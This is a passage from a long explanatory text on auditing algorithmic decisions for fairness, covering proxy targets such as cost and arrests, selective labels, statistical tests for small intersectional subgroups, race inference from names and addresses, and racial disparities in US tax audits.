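| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing cost with a closer measure of need as the model's target nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute the 46.5% figure to this change. They are still right that an audit should name the proxies and record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

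Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary validity checks would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed as a reliable measure of care use and the model would have been cleared, whereas Jacobs and Wallach find that cost fails several of the checks. The result depends on the construct that cost is meant to measure. Cost is a good measure of care received but a poor measure of care needed, so the checks help only if someone first states which of the two the programme is for.

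### What happened next

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tested a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a future version, but their paper does not document any change in hospitals.

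Later work has turned the lesson into checks that developers can run earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares groups by how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and white patients on this measure was 0.47 when the model predicted total cost and indistinguishable from zero when it predicted chronic conditions. Significant differences remained among lower-risk patients even after the target changed. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, people who document health data should flag proxy variables, such as cost used in place of need.

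A growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from tools that use a patient's race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Removing race would not have fixed the care-management score, which already left it out.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests as reoffending, although arrests also depend on where police look for crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle that found higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same, because of where the city concentrated its police.

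Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one and 50% in the other, and never arrest anyone by mistake. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that gave everyone in the first neighbourhood a 30% risk and everyone in the second a 20% risk would be calibrated to arrests, but it would wrongly rank the first neighbourhood as more dangerous.

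The record can also make a good tool look unfair. Judged against arrests, a tool that labelled exactly the 400 reoffenders in each neighbourhood as higher risk would have a positive predictive value of 75% in the first and 50% in the second. Its false positive rates would be 14% (100 of 700) and 25% (200 of 800), because reoffenders the police never caught would count as false positives.

### When only some outcomes are visible

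Even an accurate record may cover only people selected by an earlier decision. A child-protection agency, for example, may learn the outcome of a hotline call only if a worker decides to investigate. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known a version of it called verification bias, which arises when doctors give only some patients the definitive test.

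In practice, the lender with groups A and B would see outcomes only for the 800 applicants it approved. It could calculate the positive predictive value, but the true positive rate depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. In group A, the rate could be anywhere from 41% (350/850), if all 500 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. In group B, the range is 23% to 100%, so the lender could not tell whether it satisfied equal opportunity.

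Researchers need further assumptions to narrow such ranges. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, which fits a model to approved applicants and uses its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. This works if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would repay at the same rate, and if the lender approved some applicants of every kind. A strict cut-off breaks the second condition because nobody below it gets a loan.

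The first condition fails if the decision-maker acted on something that isn't in the file, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values.

Expert judgement can fill some gaps in the observed outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose supplementing these outcomes with cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If the experts share a prejudice, however, the added data would reproduce it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered. It compares predictions for these patients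 with experts' guesses and keeps these patients separate from those with known outcomes.

### Choosing among imperfect targets

Developers usually have to choose between targets with different faults. If they rejected every flawed proxy, they would often have nothing left to predict, and the doctor or judge who decided instead might rely on the same records. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, since people with poor access to care may never be diagnosed. But if Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health is even larger than the recorded one, which strengthens the case against using cost. Predicting cost was also defensible, because the programme aimed partly to save money and the industry judged its algorithms by how well they predicted spending.

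Coston offers a statistical test for one kind of bad target. The test compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race. In an illustration with law school data, a model trained to predict first-year grades passed for gender but failed for race, even when the training was modified to hide race. The result for race is hard to interpret because about 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average log loss, a standard penalty for wrong predictions, of about 0.25, while giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades produces 0.69. The model could therefore appear better at predicting race than grades without containing any information about race. Coston recalibrates the predictions for each outcome, but this does not remove the difference.

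If no better target is available, developers can still choose which information a model uses. The usual advice is to include everything. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show when this backfires. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the information the model already has and Z an additional feature. If Ŷ is the best prediction of Y′ from X and Z, adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

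E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together are never negative, because Z can only reduce the unexplained variation in the proxy. Adding Z can therefore reduce the error only if, among people with the same X, higher predictions go with higher true outcomes. In the simplest case, developers should drop a feature that is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction.

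A person's neighbourhood can affect their chance of arrest separately from how much crime they commit. If police catch 75% of offences in one area and 50% in another, someone with three past arrests has probably committed about four offences in the first area or six in the second. Of two people with three arrests each, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested for any new one. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as a feature will give that person the higher risk score.

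Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. They used real rearrests as the proxy but had to simulate actual offending. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of offending if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. Including neighbourhood was better if they assumed that these people offended enough more than the others. The data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

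Their health example has firmer evidence because it includes a measure of illness. Using a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, they trained two models to predict cost. The first used demographics, past spending and current health, and the second used only current health. At every programme size, the second model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients.

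A model given only the number of conditions must predict the average cost across groups E and F, which is about $5,400 for two conditions, $10,000 for four and $13,700 for six. It therefore ranks everyone by need, although its target is still cost. But it overestimates costs in group F and underestimates them in group E, so it would fail the calibration test that the harmful score passed.

More information generally helps when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error. It can also help when the system predicts the outcome itself. In the diabetes estimates, for example, leaving out race would probably have made the predictions less accurate. So whether removing race from a medical tool helps patients depends partly on what the tool predicts.

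## How can an audit test many small groups?

Even when a system predicts the right thing, an auditor who compares subgroups soon finds that many have too few people to compare. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2^10 = 1,024 subgroups. Suppose each attribute applies to 20% of people, independently of the others, and the auditor has records on 10,000 applicants. About 1,070 applicants will have none of the ten attributes. A subgroup whose members have five particular attributes and lack the other five will average about one person, and 848 of the 1,024 subgroups will average about four people or fewer.

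Real attributes often have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 2,592 subgroups, formed from three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before counting age. In the hospital data described in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), 2,689 of 5,000 diabetes patients were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Auditors often leave out such small subgroups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide the harm they are looking for.

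### How far a rate must fall

Suppose a system selects 40% of a very large pool of applicants. The table shows how low a subgroup's selection rate must be for an auditor to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that it differs from everyone else's.

| Subgroup size | Most members selected | Selection rate | Ratio to everyone else's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 0.33 |
| 150 | 48 | 32.0% | 0.80 |
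| 1,500 | 563 | 37.5% | 0.94 |

If the system's true selection rate for the 15-person subgroup were 20%, half the rate for everyone else, the auditor would have only a 40% chance of detecting the gap. In the subgroup of 1,500, the auditor can detect a gap of 2.5 percentage points, although a gap that small may not matter much.

A fixed limit such as the four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness, because it can flag differences that are due to chance. It would flag the small subgroup if four of its 15 members were selected, but a system that treated everyone alike would select four or fewer of them about 22% of the time.

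### Size-adaptive testing

The figures in the table come from applying a method that Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, designed for subgroups of very different sizes. It works as follows:

1. Count the people selected and rejected in the subgroup, and those selected and rejected outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test, which relies on a large-sample approximation.
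3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian test.
4. Report the gap with a 95% interval, and flag the subgroup if the interval excludes zero.

The Wald test works like the z test on the pymetrics data, but it compares the subgroup with everyone else and estimates the uncertainty of each rate separately. It divides the gap by

√[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀]

where s₁ and n₁ are the subgroup's selection rate and size, and s₀ and n₀ are those of everyone else.

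The formula is unreliable for tiny subgroups. If nobody in the subgroup is selected, s₁(1 − s₁) is zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to the subgroup's rate. In US census data, Ferrara and colleagues had a subgroup of two girls under 18, and their model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a subgroup of two people.

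The Bayesian test treats every possible selection rate as equally plausible, then updates this with the counts. It draws many plausible pairs of rates, one for the subgroup and one for everyone else, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. For the two girls, this interval runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so the data show almost nothing. For the subgroup of 15, two selections leave a 1.8% probability that the true rate is above 40%, which is below the 2.5% allowed in each tail. With three selections, the probability rises to 6.5%, which is over the limit.

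Some subgroups are too small for an audit to detect any disadvantage, however badly the system treats them. If a system selects 10% of people, a subgroup needs at least 35 members for the rejection of every member to be statistically significant. After n straight rejections, the probability that the subgroup's true selection rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^(n + 1), which first falls below 2.5% when n is 35. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the range of subgroup sizes below this minimum the "no-power zone". For selective jobs, this zone may contain most of the subgroups an auditor cares about.

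Ferrara and colleagues compared their size-adaptive test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the COMPAS and census data. They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a model on two-thirds of it and audited the predictions for the rest. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit signalled a violation in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result every time. In a large census subgroup, the test found a disparity that was too small for the fixed limit to flag. However, the test's result for another census subgroup changed between splits. No single cut-off on the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues reproduced the test's results.

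The choice of 30 as the minimum count made little difference. Across all splits and subgroups of the census data, the method flagged 1,159 violations with a minimum of 1 and between 1,096 and 1,098 with each minimum tested from 10 to 1,000.

### When the test finds nothing

A subgroup that an audit doesn't flag may still be treated unfairly. Himmelreich and colleagues make the burden of proof explicit by setting a minimum standard, such as 70% accuracy for every subgroup, and offering two ways to apply it. In the optimist's version, a system passes unless the data show that some subgroup falls below the standard. In the pessimist's version, it passes only if the data show that every subgroup exceeds the standard.

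Suppose a system is right about 80% of the members of each of two subgroups, one of 15 people and one of 1,500. The 90% interval for its accuracy is 63% to 97% in the smaller subgroup and 78% to 82% in the larger. If the required accuracy is, say, 70%, an optimistic audit, which uses the top of each interval, passes the system. A pessimistic audit, which uses the bottom, fails it because of the smaller subgroup. The pessimistic audit seems better suited to decisions that can do serious damage, but with enough small subgroups almost no system could pass it.

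The choice also affects whether developers want more data. Under the optimist's version, a developer might avoid collecting data that could reveal a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection by training models on growing samples of standard datasets. Scores generally rose under both versions, because more data also improved the models.

They find that weighting by subgroup size creates a worse incentive. The weighted gap shrinks as a subgroup's share of the data falls, so a developer could pass the audit by under-representing a badly served subgroup.

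### False discoveries

An auditor who ran 1,024 tests of an even-handed system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would expect about 51 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real disparities. If the system rejected all 15 members of the small subgroup, the p-value would be about 0.0006, still more than ten times the corrected threshold.

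The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict approach in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off equal to its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its cut-off and flags that subgroup and all those ranked before it.

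Suppose an auditor tests ten subgroups and four of the p-values are above 0.25. The other six are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off (rank × 0.05/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 |

The fourth p-value is the last to meet its cut-off, so the auditor flags the first four subgroups, including the second, whose p-value missed its cut-off. The auditor would flag five subgroups without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

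The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Subgroups can overlap, as women and Black women do, so an auditor may need a stricter version. Himmelreich and colleagues say their simple tests need extending for the same reason.

### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

Testing each subgroup separately ignores what the others reveal. A multilevel model treats the subgroups' true rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data. In its simplest form, the estimate for a subgroup is

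m + w × (s − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

where m is the average rate across subgroups, s is the subgroup's own rate, n is its size, τ is the standard deviation of the true rates, and σ² is the variance of a single decision. The smaller the subgroup, the further the model pulls its estimate towards the average.

Suppose the average selection rate is 40%, so σ² is 0.24, and most subgroups differ little, so τ is 5 percentage points. Suppose also that an employer selects 20% of Black women.

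| Black women in the data | Weight on their own rate (w) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 30% |
| 1,500 | 0.94 | 21% |

With 15 women, the model attributes nearly all of the gap to chance. That is reasonable for a typical subgroup, but an auditor checking for intersectional discrimination is looking for an unusual one. More elaborate multilevel models predict each subgroup's rate from race and sex separately, then pull the estimate towards that prediction. This doesn't help when race and sex have no separate effects, as in the earlier table, where Black women and white men lost out equally.

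Herlihy and colleagues developed a related method, structured regression. It starts from the raw estimate Z for each subgroup and looks for coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (1/σ_a²) × (θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² + λ × Σ|θ_j|

The first sum runs over subgroups, and σ_a² is the variance of subgroup a's raw estimate, so precise estimates count for more. The features φ_a record the subgroup's race, sex and age, the full combination of the three, and other facts such as its members' average number of earlier hospital stays. The second sum penalises large coefficients. The method returns the raw estimates if λ is zero and gives every subgroup the same estimate if λ is very large. The researchers choose the value of λ that gives the best predictions on data held back from the fit.

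Researchers tested structured regression on a model they had trained to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's results on 73,988 admissions as the truth, then tried to estimate them from samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw estimates, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer, and performed about as well as two older methods that pull estimates towards an average. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should.

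These accuracy figures are averages over subgroups, so they can improve while the estimate for an unusual subgroup gets worse. The penalty can also set the coefficient for a combination to zero. The estimate for older Hispanic women would then include only the separate effects of age, ethnicity and sex, without any interaction between them.

Herlihy and colleagues offer a separate test for interactions, which checks whether adding combinations of attributes significantly improves a model's fit. This test also needs enough data. They found no detectable variation in false negative rates between the subgroups of diabetes patients, but attributed this to small samples rather than equal treatment. Auditors who use any of these methods should therefore publish the raw rates and subgroup sizes alongside the adjusted estimates.

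### Bounds from single-attribute data

An audit can also use data on each attribute separately to estimate how bad the outcome could be for the worst-off subgroup. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, study this for the largest ratio between any two subgroups, which differential fairness also uses.

If the attributes are statistically independent both among all applicants and among those selected, the selection ratios multiply. For example, if women are selected at 0.8 times the rate of men and Black applicants at 0.8 times the rate of white applicants, Black women are selected at 0.64 times the rate of white men. With ten attributes and a ratio of 0.9 for each, the worst-off subgroup is selected at 0.35 times the rate of the best-off, even though every attribute taken alone passes the four-fifths rule.

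Molina and Loiseau's exact result also covers rejections, so it requires independence among the rejected too. They say these conditions almost never hold. For yes-or-no decisions, the conditions can all hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. If two attributes both raised the chance of selection and were independent among the selected and among the rejected, they would tend to occur together in the whole pool.

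Their general bound adds a penalty for dependence. Pick a decision at random, then pick two subgroups at random in proportion to their shares of the people who received it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two subgroups' rates is at most

2√2 × s*/√δ + the sum of the single-attribute log ratios

where s* measures how far the attributes are from independence, both overall and among people with the same decision. The sum adds each attribute's largest log ratio for the same outcome, and the bound uses whichever outcome gives the larger total.

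The bound can be very loose. In the earlier table with selection rates of 20% and 60%, sex and race each have a log ratio of zero, and s* is about 0.39. With δ at 0.1, the bound on the logarithm is 3.5, which allows one subgroup's rate to be 34 times another's, although the largest actual ratio is 3.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 1990 US census data covering about 2.5 million people, with eight protected attributes at a time, and also found a large gap between the bound and the true value. Adding up the single-attribute log ratios came reasonably close to the true value on average, and closer when they merged related attributes wherever the data allowed. The sum is useful as a rough estimate but can't rule out a hidden harm, since it is zero in the 20% and 60% example.

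### Auditing as a search

An auditor who only wants to find the worst-treated subgroup may not need an estimate for every subgroup. A subgroup such as "women over 50" specifies some attributes and leaves the rest open, so each yes-or-no attribute has three options. Ten attributes therefore give 59,049 combinations (3^10), and a computer can check them all. Forty attributes give about 12 billion billion, which is too many to check one by one.

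Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is equivalent to a prediction problem. Suppose a system selects half of all applicants. A rule that predicts its decisions from protected attributes alone, and does better than guessing, must divide people into groups with different selection rates. If the rule is right with probability 1/2 + γ, then either the people it predicts will be selected or the rest form a subgroup with a size-weighted gap of at least γ/2. In the fairness gerrymandering example, where a system accepts only Black men and white women, the rule "predict selection for Black men" is right 75% of the time, so γ is 0.25. Black men make up a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points above average, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which equals γ/2.

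Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. "Weak" means the rule only has to beat guessing by some margin, and "agnostic" means there may be no perfect rule. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem for every dataset, even if the rules are simple combinations of attributes or weighted scores with a cut-off. No efficient algorithm can therefore audit every dataset either. But the worst cases may be rare, and ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules in practice.

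Kearns and colleagues used this idea to train fairer systems through a game between two algorithms, an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest gap between its false positive rate and the average, weighted by the subgroup's size, and adds a penalty if this weighted gap exceeds a set limit. The learner looks for a classifier that minimises errors plus the accumulated penalties. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices, and the final system picks at random among the learner's classifiers.

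The researchers tested this on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could form subgroups from 18 attributes related to race, and both algorithms used linear regression as a shortcut. The resulting systems ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21% with no gap that the auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. A weighted gap of 0.025 can still be serious, since it could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data. The researchers measured these results on their training data.

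If the search finds a harmed subgroup, the auditor can confirm the result on new data, which guards against false discoveries. If it finds nothing, the shortcut may have missed the subgroup. Hsu and colleagues found an efficient search with a guarantee for attributes that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and subgroups defined by an above-average weighted score. Every such subgroup contains exactly half the population, so the guarantee doesn't cover small minorities. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that if the cut-off for the score can be anywhere, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed even to tell whether a harmed subgroup exists. Race and sex are also not normally distributed, although auditors can test whether a dataset has the properties the method needs.

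### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. As Kearns and colleagues describe it, Hébert-Johnson and others introduced the concept in 2017. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen collection. For every score v and every subgroup g,

P(positive outcome | score = v, member of g) ≈ v

Suppose a lender scores equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and predicts that each person has a 60% chance of repaying. In fact, 70% of the Black women and white men repay, and 50% of the others. The score is calibrated for each sex and each race, but it underestimates Black women's repayment rate by 10 points. If the lender requires a 65% chance of repayment, it will refuse Black women even though their actual rate meets its standard.

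Developers can correct such a score by repeatedly finding a subgroup and score level where the predictions are wrong, then adjusting those predictions. Each step requires a search like the auditor's, so it can be equally hard. Multicalibration doesn't require equal selection rates or error rates, and it depends on the recorded outcome. The hospital score that predicted every patient's cost exactly would be multicalibrated for cost, even though it denied extra care to sicker patients in group F.

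### Who chooses the attributes

All these methods need someone to supply the attributes. Kearns and colleagues used 18 attributes related to race and left out sex, though they acknowledged that other attributes arguably deserved protection too. Himmelreich and colleagues write their tests for "all relevant groups" and do not derive that list from data. They describe the problem of small groups as partly moral, and they require that the standard not be lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination. An auditor needs history and law to identify those groups, because a table of selection rates does not record why a group matters.

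The right list of attributes also depends on the place and the decision. Himmelreich and colleagues cite discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing, French people of Maghrebi origin in employment, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A company that audits itself could choose attributes on which it expects to do well, or add so many that every subgroup is too small to test.

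Testing fewer subgroups, chosen in advance for good reasons, makes harms easier to detect. With 20 subgroups instead of 1,024, the Bonferroni cut-off rises from 0.00005 to 0.0025, and the rejection of all 15 members of a small subgroup becomes significant. The auditor can then search more widely for harms that nobody suspected and test any findings on new data.

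## How can disparities be measured when race, disability or income is not recorded?

An auditor needs to know who belongs to each subgroup to compare them, but this information often has not been collected. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how US credit card and car-loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could not legally ask applicants their race, except as a voluntary question for checking compliance. Health plans could ask new members about race and ethnicity, but not existing members.

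People who are asked their race do not always give it. North Carolina required voters to state their race when registering until 1993, then made the question optional. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics hiring data had no recorded race.

The answers also depend on the categories offered. Since 1966, large US employers have had to file a yearly count of their workers by sex and race, the EEO-1 report, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law. According to the EEOC (2026), the form at first counted only four "minority groups" and did not record the race of anyone else. Until a change announced in 2005, the preferred method was for employers to identify a worker's race by sight. The change also added a category for people of two or more races. Employers could later report non-binary workers in a comment field, but DCI Consulting's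 *When Will the 2026 EEO-1 Filing Portal Open?* (2026) notes that the agency removed this option to comply with an executive order. The EEOC has never required reports on disability, although Congress gave it the power to do so in 1990.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

Auditors without race data often estimate it. A widely used US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data on how common a surname is in each racial group and how each group is spread across neighbourhoods. To compare Black people with everyone else, let s be a person's surname and g the neighbourhood. The odds that the person is Black are

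P(Black)/P(not Black) × P(s | Black)/P(s | not Black) × P(g | Black)/P(g | not Black)

Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a person is Black start at 12 to 88. If a surname belongs to 6 in 1,000 Black people and 2 in 1,000 others, it multiplies the odds by three. If a neighbourhood is home to 4 in 100,000 Black people and 2 in 100,000 others, it doubles them. The odds that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black are therefore 72 to 88, a probability of 45%. Some versions also use first names, and a first name four times as common among Black people as among others would raise the probability to 77%.

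Multiplying the ratios assumes that, within each racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, so the method can count the same evidence twice.

### Two ways to estimate the gap

Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender to show how errors arise. The lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group G makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and group H makes up the rest of each. The lender records where applicants live but not their group. The first two policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

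| Policy | Group G approved (richer, poorer) | Group H approved (richer, poorer) | True gap (points) | Gap using likeliest group | Gap weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours treated alike | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group H favoured | 70%, 20% | 80%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group G favoured | 80%, 30% | 70%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The common shortcut assigns each person to their most likely group, so everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as a member of G and everyone in the poorer one as a member of H. Under the first policy, the 30 members of H who got loans then count as approvals for G, and the 30 members of G who were rejected count as rejections for H. The estimated gap is therefore 100 percentage points, while the true gap is 40.

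The alternative is to weight people by probability, counting each resident of the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of G and 0.3 of a member of H. This assigns both groups the neighbourhood's average approval rate, which is correct if the lender treats neighbours alike. The method understates the gap between the groups if members of H are approved less often than their neighbours in G, and overstates it if they are approved more often.

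Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. They estimated race from the census tract alone and compared the results with those from the recorded data. Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Requiring a 90% probability before assigning a group left 63% of applicants unclassified and increased the exaggeration.

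Such errors can have legal consequences. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method overestimates disparities.

### Bounds on the gap

An auditor can also report the full range of disparities consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou developed bounds of this kind in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Suppose a tax agency audits 11 of the 1,000 residents of a neighbourhood that is 80% Black, and 5 of the 1,000 residents of one that is 20% Black. Anywhere from none to all 16 of the audited residents could be Black, so the audit rate for Black residents could be anywhere from 1.6 percentage points below the rate for other residents to 1.6 points above it. The bounds require very few assumptions, but in this example they don't show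 which group is audited at a higher rate.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in real tax data and derived narrower bounds from two estimates. The first weights people by their probability of belonging to each group. In the example, it gives audit rates of 0.98% for Black people and 0.62% for others, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. The audit rate rises by 0.6 points between probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the line implies a gap of 1.0 point.

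Let Y be 1 for a person the agency audits and 0 otherwise, B be 1 for a Black person and 0 otherwise, and b be the estimated probability that the person is Black. If D is the true gap and the probabilities are accurate, then in large samples

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The true gap lies between the two if both covariances are positive, meaning that, on average, Black people face more audits than others with the same estimated probability, and people with higher estimated probabilities face more audits than others of the same race. Both conditions need checking against data that record race.

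### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the agency audited 780,627 in its ordinary operations. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns, and for the rest the researchers used whichever of the three they had.

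To check the estimates, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that list race. The estimated probabilities tracked the true shares reasonably well, though they seemed somewhat too low among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Both covariances were positive, as the bounds require. Registered voters in one state may not represent all taxpayers, but the results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the country and when they repeated the check in six other states.

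The weighted estimate gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 points. The linear estimate gives a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Returns for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 showed comparable gaps.

The audit gap exists partly because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audited 1.45% of claimants compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. This difference accounts for 70% to 73% of the overall gap in the main breakdown, and for 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns.

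An audit can harm even someone who did nothing wrong. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, and people who do not reply typically lose the money they claimed.

### What the IRS chose to look for

The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically and does not use race, so the gap is unlikely to come from treating identical returns differently by race. Differences in unpaid tax do not explain the gap either, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

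To test other explanations, Elzayn and colleagues used audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem because the IRS did not choose these taxpayers on suspicion. They simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants to audit. Two of these rank claimants by the total tax they underreported, and two by the amount they overclaimed in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax.

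| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Whether Black taxpayers are audited more or less often than others depends on which errors the audits target. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Weighted estimates of the share of returns with this error are 26.6% for Black claimants and 16.3% for others. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates among Black taxpayers contribute, because the rules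 can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

IRS documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits, and the simulation with that target comes close to the actual audit rates. This evidence is indirect because the details of the IRS models are confidential, but it is fairly strong. The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of who overclaimed credits would still produce a gap of 1.08 points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

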